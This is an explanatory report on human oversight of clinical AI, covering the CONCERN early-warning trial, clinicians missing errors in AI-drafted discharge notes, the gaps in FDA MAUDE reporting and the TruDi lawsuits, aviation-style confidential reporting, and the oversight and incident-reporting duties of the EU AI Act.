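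There were 181 deaths in the CONCERN group and 265 in the other group. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that 0.55% of patients died compared with 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in the CONCERN group (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). The preprint reports that hospital stays were also 11.2% shorter, although its averages of 157.9 and 172.7 hours imply 8.6%. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which may be how the system saved lives, if doctors moved patients while there was still time to treat them. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for other clinicians, would want a hospital to expand its intensive care before adopting the system.

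The trial counted a death only if it was the first serious event recorded for that patient. Since the CONCERN units transferred more patients to intensive care, some deaths after a transfer may not have been counted. These are unlikely to explain the result, because after adjustment the units had roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more unexpected transfers than they would have had without CONCERN. Nearly all of the extra patients transferred would have had to die to cancel out the benefit.

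It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from the nurses' knowledge, because the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with an equally visible icon based on pulse and blood pressure. Systems based on such vital signs have had mixed results, but they also differ from CONCERN in who sees the warning and how staff respond.

Even so, the trial supports a role for professionals that doesn't depend on their catching AI errors. The nurses improved the system's output by supplying information it could not have had otherwise. A hospital could still need nurses to watch patients even if it accepted every argument against having a doctor approve each output.

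### What happens if nurses observe less

Rossetti told Columbia University Irving Medical Center in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. No published trial has tested what happens when that input declines, but several failures are easy to foresee from the design.

On a badly understaffed ward, a worried nurse may have time only for the required checks. CONCERN would then receive an ordinary pattern of checks and might show green for a patient who was getting worse. This failure is harder to notice than a broken thermometer, which leaves an obvious gap in the data, because extra checks are also absent when patients are well. The trial offers some reassurance, since the system still seemed to help during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of staff. A more severe or longer shortage could have a different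 effect.

Automation could weaken the signal even if nobody neglects a patient. If a monitor records blood pressure every few minutes, the timing of the readings no longer reflects a nurse's decision. The same would happen if managers required hourly checks for every patient. Software that writes nurses' comments for them could also make a worried nurse's comments read like a calm nurse's.

The icon may also change the behaviour it is based on. A nurse who sees green might skip an extra visit, which would help keep the icon green. If she sees red, she might check more often and keep the icon red after the patient has recovered. A hospital using CONCERN should therefore track how many optional observations each ward records, and retest the model when that number or the charting rules change.

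### Checking notes that AI has written

Clinicians increasingly check records that they did not write. *The doctor's blind spot* cites a 2025 analysis finding that about 30% of physician practices had adopted AI scribes. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, about 95% of AI-written notes were free of significant errors. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would still have about one note a day with a significant error.

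*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main results of a randomised trial that shows which errors doctors remove. The trial took place in a children's emergency department and was posted on medRxiv in October 2026. The researchers assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

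Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the child's record did not support (82%), but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). Overall, they caught 55% of these errors. With so few errors, both rates are imprecise, but the gap between them is too wide to be due to chance.

A doctor who has just examined a child may well notice an invented symptom. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss because it replaces something that really was in the notes. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either looks plausible in a list of past illnesses.

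The researchers rated none of the errors in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. Similarly, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. But the trial had only 58 AI-assisted records, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could be as high as about 5%. The AI drafts made no difference to how well families understood the information, the trial's main outcome.

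A hospital could overestimate how carefully its doctors read drafts if it relied on the share they edit, 83% in this trial, because many edits have little to do with accuracy. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians correct names, doses and details of tests, but they also turn paragraphs into lists, move text between headings and cut repetition. Yesil sensibly recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find the errors that remain.

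Editing can also remove useful material. In Song, Park and colleagues' *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians in South Korea produced notes on 50 cases, both by hand and by editing AI drafts. JUCM reports that the edited notes scored better than the handwritten ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03), but the unedited drafts scored highest for completeness, at 4.34. This difference is a reason to check what the doctors deleted, although they may have cut details that nobody needed.

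Missing information is probably the hardest error to spot. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that 6.8% of unedited AI summaries at a Dutch hospital scored low on completeness because the model had left information out. British doctors raised the same worry in *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026), while a London hospital trust was piloting such a tool. To find an omission, a doctor has to remember the case or reread the original record, and rereading it uses up the time the draft was meant to save.

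Editing AI drafts may save little time anyway. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a 2025 pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, in which 17 eye doctors wrote documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster, but this difference could be due to chance, and they took longer to write referrals. A larger trial might find a clearer saving, but it would also have to show that the faster doctors were still reading the drafts.

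### How an error becomes "ground truth"

Developers train or test a model against a set of answers called the ground truth. In medicine, these answers often come from signed records, so an error that a doctor overlooks can become part of the ground truth.

In a hypothetical case, an AI scribe expands "MS" to multiple sclerosis for a patient who has mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the doctor signs the note. At the patient's next admission, another AI tool summarises the old notes and repeats the diagnosis. Another doctor finds multiple sclerosis in both documents and takes the second as independent confirmation of the first. A clerk adds the code for the disease to the patient's file. Years later, a developer uses the records of everyone with that code to train a model that predicts how multiple sclerosis will progress.

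One such error in a single patient's record, among thousands, would do little damage. Random errors make a model less precise, but they partly cancel out. If an AI scribe expands the same abbreviation wrongly in every hospital, however, the error is consistent, and a model can learn it as if it were a fact about the disease.

Testing against signed records creates a further problem, because the AI's own mistakes can end up in the answer key. Using the earlier symbols, the AI disagrees with the signed record when the professional has corrected a wrong output or wrongly changed a right one:

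apparent error rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

A hospital that judges its AI by how rarely doctors change the output could mistake careless review for an excellent product, and relax the review further. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewers add no errors of their own. If they catch 82% of the AI's errors, it appears to be wrong in 8.2% of cases. If they catch only 27%, it appears to be wrong in 2.7%, and if they approve everything, it appears perfect.

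To measure the real error rate, a hospital needs some answers the AI has not influenced, such as biopsy results or notes clinicians wrote without seeing the AI's version. Keeping every AI draft with the final text would let developers see which statements a person had changed, but not which of the unchanged ones that person had checked.

Good documentation helps with this kind of repair. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a team collecting data at sea that kept such thorough field notes that they included the time of a lunch break, a detail that later saved a large part of the dataset. Without such notes, a team may have to throw the data away. It is unclear how much unchecked AI text is already in medical datasets, and if hospitals have kept only the signed version, it will be difficult to find out.

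AI can also do some of the checking. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recognise good discharge summaries. They first needed clinicians to grade 1,876 summaries, and a model trained on such grades may miss the same errors as the graders. If clinicians tend to overlook wrong abbreviations, for example, the model may learn to accept them.

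### Sensors and patients' own answers

One could object that much of this work needs no professional. A monitor would not have recorded 28 breaths a minute for a patient taking 18, and it can take a reading every minute overnight. Patients know better than nurses how much pain they are in and whether they have been taking their pills. If sensors and questionnaires can supply the data, CONCERN might be a clever use of staff whom hospitals will soon need less.

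For routine measurements, the objection is largely right. A nurse who copies numbers from a screen into a record adds little and may make typing errors. Automated warnings can also identify patients in danger. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of patients who triggered an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others. However, the hospital's response after a nurse was told about an alert did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care.

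Sensors also need people to maintain them and to interpret gaps in their data. Developers told Sambasivan and colleagues that errors arose when nobody serviced eye-screening equipment every 12 months, and that wind and rain moved traffic cameras until the models processing their images failed. When a sensor stops sending data, the reason can be hard to tell. One researcher recalled a medication-tracking system for older people that stopped receiving data from a user, who turned out to have died. The same researcher feared that in mental health, a gap in the data might mean that someone was getting worse. A professional could phone or visit to find out.

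No one yet knows whether sensors could replace the nurses CONCERN relies on. Better sensors might detect paleness or slight confusion. A fair test would compare CONCERN with continuous monitoring on similar wards, using equally visible warnings and the same rules for responding. Until someone runs that trial, a hospital that cuts bedside observation because it has bought monitors is taking a risk that no one can estimate from the existing evidence.

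Patients' answers have different gaps. Someone who is unconscious, very young or confused may be unable to answer, and others forget the name or dose of a drug. The Oxford study of chatbots suggested that people may also leave out or soften the most important detail. These gaps are more serious when a service prescribes without the full medical record, an issue in Utah's pilots, because it may have nothing to check the patient's account against. Someone who badly wants a prescription renewed also has a reason to play down the drug's side effects. Pharmacy records and home blood pressure readings can fill some of these gaps if the service asks for them and a person or well-tested software compares them with what the patient said.

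## Are AI errors reported, and do reports lead to repairs?

A professional who corrects an AI system's mistake protects one patient, but later patients benefit only if someone who can change the system learns of the mistake. Good corrections can also hide a fault. The call workers in Allegheny County compensated for many risk scores that were too low, apparently without realising that the tool was broken, so they had no reason to report it.

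### From a mistake to a repair

A useful report goes through six steps:

- someone notices the error;
- she connects it to the AI;
- she files a report;
- someone classifies the report so that others can find it;
- the report reaches a person who is able to fix the system;
- the reporter hears what happened next.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system makes 1,000 errors. Staff notice 400 of them and realise that the AI was responsible for 200. They report 20 of these, and an investigator searching for AI faults could find 10 of the reports. That is one findable report for every 100 errors, without counting how many reports lead to repairs.

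The rates multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The filing rate has the most room for improvement here. If staff reported every error they had traced to the AI, there would be 100 findable reports, compared with 25 if they noticed every error but nothing else changed.

Ten reports may be enough to reveal a single fault that caused all 1,000 errors. But if 100 separate faults caused 10 errors each, each fault would have slightly less than a 10% chance of producing a findable report, and about 90 would stay hidden. The shortage of findable reports also weakens the earlier argument that doctors who individually miss most errors can together detect a recurring fault. If an error occurs 50 times and doctors have a 10% chance of noticing it each time, somebody will almost certainly notice it. But if only 1% of occurrences lead to a findable report, there is only about a 40%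 chance that an investigator could learn of the fault.

The experiments with wrong advice showed why many errors go unnoticed. In simulations where AI drafted replies to patients' messages, 75% of physicians missed the error when a draft contained one, according to Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the American hospital group MedStar Health. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reported his remarks from an event.

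Ratwani also warned that staff who notice a problem may blame something other than the AI. For example, a doctor who finds a wrong diagnosis in an old note will probably assume that a colleague made the mistake, even if an AI scribe did. Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's programme for evaluating AI, said at the same event that patients and staff may not even know that AI is influencing care.

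Hospitals report too few problems with medical devices of any kind. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* attributes this to staff who do not connect the harm with the device or do not know how to report it, and to a common culture of not reporting. A doctor who signed an AI-written draft with a mistake in it has another reason not to report the problem, because the report would also show that she missed the mistake.

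A report can also reach the right people and have no effect. Colleen Taylor's warning about Robodebt reached the department's leadership, but the scheme continued for more than two years. Telling people what happened to their reports comes too late to help with the original error, but it affects whether they report the next one, because a nurse who heard nothing about her earlier reports has little reason to write another.

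### What MAUDE collects

The main public collection of device reports in the United States is the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE). Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers and importers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. Hospitals can choose whether to report malfunctions. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five days for a manufacturer that has to act quickly to protect the public.

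Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that doctors, nurses, patients and carers can also report to the FDA, but don't have to. So the people most likely to see an AI system go wrong have no legal duty to tell the regulator, although the company that made it does.

These rules date from when medical devices were mostly hardware, such as stents and hip implants. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how badly the rules suit AI. A system gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. This one case can't show whether the system malfunctioned, because the estimate left a 20% chance of no disease. If the system gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 of them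 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. But MAUDE collects reports of individual events, none of which would reveal this fault.

The same difficulty affects drift, in which a system gets worse because the patients, or the links between their symptoms and diseases, have changed since it was trained. Babic and colleagues found no way to report drift in MAUDE, since it is not an adverse event. They found the same problem with reporting a higher error rate in one ethnic group. They also imagine a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Doctors would have no reason to call that a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the FDA would hear about it.

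These rules do not cover all AI. In-house risk scores and general-purpose chatbots that reach patients without a regulator's review may have no manufacturer required to report their faults.

Reports that do arrive are often hard to use. Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. None of the reports included the location of the event, and 32% had no date for it. In 73%, it was unclear whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Date and place matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because the same software can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

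Each report is categorized as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and these categories can also mislead. The two reports marked as deaths both concerned people who used a blood glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. In a report marked as an injury, a heart test had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care, but the company found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Conversely, the only two reports about a remote patient-monitoring platform were marked as malfunctions. In both, the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could easily have killed someone.

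Reports about AI are hard to find among all the others. Most regulators' databases have no label for AI, according to Ong and colleagues, who surveyed 20 of them around the world. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but its threshold for including a device is unclear. Approvals, adverse events and recalls are usually in different databases, and one product may have different names in different countries. Ong and colleagues tried using software to sort the reports, but it was not accurate enough. Wang, Lyell and colleagues have also developed text classifiers to do this, because having experts read the reports is slow and expensive.

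Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which a device is used. These reports would record drift without waiting for an injury, but they would only cover changes the manufacturer knows about. A company may not know, for example, that a hospital has started using its triage tool in intensive care.

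### Why the counts give no rate of harm

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described harm, 9% described disruption to care and 4% described near misses. Most of the rest described hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances.

The 16% is the share of reports that described harm (43 of 266), not the share of uses or errors that led to it. A single mammography device accounted for 184 of the reports. Much of the harm had little to do with wrong predictions. Of the 43 reports of harm, 23 involved extra exposure to X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a failed scan, and three involved a moving scanner arm hitting the patient. Algorithm errors were the main cause in only 25 of the 266 reports. Problems getting data into the device were far more common,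 at 82%.

Mistakes in using the devices contributed to the problem in only 18 reports, but 10 of those described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about faults in the devices. This doesn't prove that such mistakes are more dangerous than faults, because manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody but may learn of a user's mistake only when a patient is injured.

The small number of near misses is just as hard to interpret. If professionals regularly catch AI errors before they do harm, near misses should greatly outnumber injuries, but there were 11 near misses and 43 reports of harm. Professionals may catch few errors, or they may catch many without reporting them. The second explanation is at least plausible, since manufacturers filed 241 of the reports and hospitals filed 11, but the MAUDE data don't show which is correct.

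Similarly, two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and the blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied. These products may be unusually faulty or popular, or their makers may be unusually conscientious. Some of the glucose reports came from customers who had used expired test strips.

MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, so researchers cannot calculate the number of reports per use for real products. Report counts alone can therefore mislead. If one AI tool has 100 reports after 10 million uses and another has two after 1,000 uses, the first has 50 times as many reports, but the second has 200 times as many per use. Even with usage data, a researcher would need to know what share of errors people report and separate the AI's contribution from that of the hardware, the staff and the patient's illness.

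Recalls are useful evidence because the company has acknowledged a problem. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, rather than a removal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of those within about 15 months of authorisation. Recalls were less common among devices with a clinical performance study (2.6%) than among those without one (7.8%).

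Their data also give a rough idea of how reports relate to repairs. Companies had recalled 14 of the 52 devices with a matching MAUDE report, and 29 of the 851 without one. Recalls were clearly more common among devices with reports, though this may be partly because popular devices attract more of both, or because a recall prompts people to report. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or among the safety notices of 18 European countries. Ren and colleagues matched the records by product and company name, so they may have missed some matches. If they missed none, about half of these recalls began with something that left no public report, such as the company's own tests.

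The 4.8% does not measure how often devices cause harm either. A device used in ten hospitals counts as much as one used in a thousand, a recall may come before anyone is hurt, and a harmful device may stay on the market because nobody has connected it with the harm.

To measure how often an AI system gives harmful advice or causes harm, researchers have to choose a set of cases and check them all. Sebin and Sebin describe a study that did this in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged that a language model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system. As far as the investigators could tell, then, harmful advice was much more common than serious harm. A count of voluntary reports would not have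 revealed either rate.

### The TruDi navigation system

Even a large number of reports about a device can settle little. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points.

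Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 investigation, compared reports about the device from before and after AI was added. In about three years on the market without AI, there were eight unconfirmed reports about the device, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After AI was added, the FDA received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These described injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, most of which allegedly happened because the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

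Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but Reuters gives no figures for the number of operations. The increase would be alarming if surgeons had used the system equally often in both periods, but if use had grown ninefold, the rate of reports per operation would be about the same. The FDA also cautions that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident and that reports alone cannot establish who or what was to blame.

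#### What the lawsuits allege

Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough had strokes after operations in Texas in June 2022 and May 2023. Surgeon Marc Dean performed both, inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Both women have sued, alleging that a carotid artery was injured and that TruDi's AI contributed. Ralph claims in her suit that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that, according to Dean's own records, Dean had no idea he was near the artery.

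Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI partly as a marketing tool, that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and that it accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations because a judge has restricted access to the supporting documents. Dean had been a consultant to Acclarent and received more than $550,000 from it between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment.

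Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any alleged injuries. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra.

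#### What the recall records show

According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), one version of the TruDi software showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed a new version of the software. The FDA attributed the fault to a change in the software's design and listed leaks of the fluid around the brain and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences. The record does not mention AI or report any injuries from the fault.

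Wrong positions also have causes that don't involve AI. RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020) records a recall of badly calibrated TruDi suction instruments more than two years before Acclarent announced the AI. A much larger recall for the same kind of fault began in November 2021, a month after the announcement. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery among the fault's possible results "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error". RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-2507-2024* (2024) describes another calibration fault.

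| Recall began | Product | Number affected | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Suction instruments | 14 | Wrong calibration |
| November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Wrong calibration |
| September 2023 | Navigation system with software version 2.3.1, when used with certain curettes | 141 | Software showed the tip in the wrong place |
| July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Wrong calibration |

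None of the four records refers to Ralph's or Fernihough's operation. The software recall came after both operations and concerned a curette, while the lawsuits describe balloon procedures. The calibration recalls concerned suction instruments, and no public information shows whether the surgeon used one of the affected instruments.

Imprecision is a known problem with sinus navigation systems. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) examined 1,565 MAUDE reports on these systems and found that 23% of the device problems were imprecise positions. Leaks of fluid from around the brain were much more common in reports of imprecision than in reports of other device faults. The analysis did not separate systems with AI from those without it.

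The reports justify investigating TruDi's AI, but they do not show that it hurt anyone. Investigators would need to know which software version was running in each operation, whether the surgeon was using the AI features, where the screen showed the instrument and where it really was. Sebin and Sebin propose that every AI incident report should record such details, including the product version, the input, the output, what the user did next and, where possible, how many times people had used the system. Versions change often, and a study cited by Sebin and Sebin found that 45% of AI radiology devices had received software updates.

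Under the 2021 recall notice, the surgeon is the person who should detect a wrong position, but he looks at the screen because he cannot easily see where the instrument is. If the lawsuits' claims are true, he had little chance of catching the error that injured his patients.

Public databases were slow to record these cases. The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects news reports of harm involving AI, added Ralph's operation in March 2026, nearly four years after the operation. *Incident 1528* (AI Incident Database, 2026), on Fernihough's operation, followed in June. Both entries rely on Reuters' reporting, so a hospital searching the database for TruDi a year earlier would have found neither case.

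#### Who investigates a report

The company that made a device often does most of the investigating when errors are reported. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one abnormal event and that no patient had been harmed. It attributed some of the other reports to the way data were displayed, but declined to explain each case fully. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell because the company has the data.

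The FDA could check such conclusions if it had enough experts. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit had left after the government's cuts in early 2025. They also said that another unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, had lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. The department that oversees the FDA replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting.

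### Reporting inside hospitals

A hospital can act on a problem without waiting for the FDA or the manufacturer, and it can collect the minor errors and near misses that MAUDE mostly lacks. Nearly every American hospital has an internal system for reporting falls, wrong doses and other incidents. MedStar has added an option to its system for staff to flag safety problems that AI may have caused.

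Ratwani, whose own organisation uses this approach, calls it "a weak solution" that will not catch much, because staff have to recognise the AI's part in a problem before they can report it. He still thinks a hospital needs some way to report problems immediately. MedStar is also working towards regular tests of its AI tools. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates hospitals, uses similar tests to check whether ordering software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Such tests avoid most of the losses in the reporting chain because the testers already know the right answers, but they find only the kinds of error that the testers thought of.

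Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms and is introducing a similar flag. It has also set up an inbox for problems that are not safety incidents, such as a tool that disrupts people's work. Clinicians who understand AI help review the reports. They investigate the cause with the people responsible for the tool but reach their own conclusion. Duke's reviews therefore involve people who did not make the product, unlike Medtronic's review of its own monitors.

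Economou says that many hospitals have no consistent way to link an incident to a particular AI system. A flag leaves the nurse to guess whether AI was involved. Hospital computers could do better by recording every AI output used in a patient's care and attaching the list to any incident form about that patient. In the invented example, staff would then report 10% of the 400 errors they noticed, whether or not they suspected the AI, and an investigator could find all 40 reports, compared with 10 before. Most incidents with a list attached would have nothing to do with AI, so a reviewer would have to sort them, but she could also see when one tool appeared unusually often.

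Reporting forms take too long to use for small errors. Ratwani says that his centre's evaluations of AI scribes find multiple errors in each consultation. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, finds two errors in each note and takes three minutes to report each error would spend two hours a day on forms. She has already corrected the draft, so a hospital that keeps both the draft and the corrected note can study her changes without giving her more work. It could reserve forms for errors that reached a patient or could have done serious harm.

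A vendor with little reason to repair a fault may leave it in place, even if it is well documented. Ratwani says that contracts for electronic health records usually protect the vendor from liability and leave the hospital with the risk, and he sees the same happening with AI. He wants vendors and hospitals to share responsibility. A hospital's contract could also, for instance, require the vendor to answer each serious report within a set time and to tell its other customers about confirmed faults. A large hospital group is more likely to get such terms than a small rural hospital.

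### Aviation's confidential reports

People who want better reporting in medicine often point to aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

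The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is still running.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the reports and can phone a reporter for details. They then remove anything that would identify the reporter. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of crimes and accidents. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. NASA sends warnings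 to the organisations that can fix a hazard, publishes a monthly newsletter with lessons from the reports, and puts the anonymous versions in a database that anyone can search.

American medicine has parts of this. Since 2005, a federal law has let hospitals send reports to patient safety organisations, which must keep them confidential, and has restricted their use in lawsuits. But taking part is voluntary, and there are dozens of these organisations. For AI errors, medicine still lacks several features of the aviation system:

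- a single, neutral national body that takes reports directly from the people who saw the problem;
- a personal benefit for the doctor or nurse who reports promptly;
- specialists who can phone her while she still remembers the details;
- a regular way of telling every hospital, and the reporter herself, what the reports revealed.

A hospital that finds a fault in an AI tool today is in much the same position as United Airlines was in 1974. It can warn its own staff and tell the vendor, but other hospitals with the same tool may not hear about the fault. The problem is worse with software, because identical copies may be making the same mistake at all of those hospitals.

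Copying NASA's system would mainly encourage staff to report the errors they notice. In the invented example, if protection from blame tripled the share of recognised AI errors that staff reported, from 10% to 30%, the number of findable reports would rise from 10 to 30. The system would do much less to help staff notice errors in the first place. A pilot who has drifted off course usually finds out within minutes, from her instruments or a controller, but a doctor who has accepted a wrong diagnosis may not find out for months, if ever.

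A voluntary reporting system for medical AI would also not show how often errors harm patients. NASA warns against using its reports to estimate how common a problem is, because they are voluntary. Many airlines fill this gap by analysing recorded data from ordinary flights, which shows how often crews approach too fast or too low, whether or not anyone files a report. The medical equivalent would be to log every AI output with the action the doctor took and, later, what happened to the patient.

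Confidentiality should protect the nurse who reports a fault but not the vendor of the faulty product, so the public record would have to keep the product's name and version. Most of NASA's reports are different because they concern what people did more than which product failed.

NASA can warn of a danger but cannot order a repair. The FAA can require airlines to fix a dangerous part by a deadline or ground the aircraft, but this works only if someone sets the deadline early enough. When Air France Flight 447 crashed, the airline had begun replacing the speed sensors that could ice up, but had not yet replaced the ones on that aircraft.

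## Laws that require a professional's involvement

Some governments legally require oversight and reporting. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, which divides responsibility between the "provider", usually the company that developed a system, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. Several American states have passed narrower laws that require a clinician's decision before an insurer refuses to pay for care.

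### Duties under the AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, including medical devices in all but the lowest risk class. They also include the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device, in which case most of these duties would not apply to it.

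Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop it safely.

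Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may be dangerous, keep its logs for at least six months, and immediately tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident.

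Article 26 therefore makes the organisation legally responsible for monitoring, data quality and error reporting. The doctor in the sepsis case would not break the Act by carelessly dismissing an alert, but her hospital might if it had given the job to someone with no training or no power to override the system.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened, usually within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures (European Commission, *Article 73*). Deployers must tell the provider about serious incidents "immediately", which the Commission interpreted as within 24 hours in draft guidelines from September 2025 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If the provider cannot be reached or does not answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer (Freshfields,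 *EU AI Act unpacked 30*).

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the Commission considers an indirect link between an AI system and the harm enough to require a report, and uses an incorrect medical analysis as an example. On that reading, the provider would still have to report the incident even if a doctor had decided to follow the analysis.

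Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) confirms in its draft guidelines that the Act contains no duty to report lesser incidents. If a doctor catches a dangerous error in time, nobody has to report this near miss under the Act, even though the same error could harm another patient.

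### When the duties apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. This gave device makers an extra 12 months, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). The articles were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

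Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because its chapter was not postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those were postponed, so it probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), published before the regulation passed, reported the view of Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, that this gives companies an incentive to launch risky systems early. Device law still applies to older medical AI products, so the exemption would mainly deprive patients of the Act's additional rules on oversight and logs. Medical software is updated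 often, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

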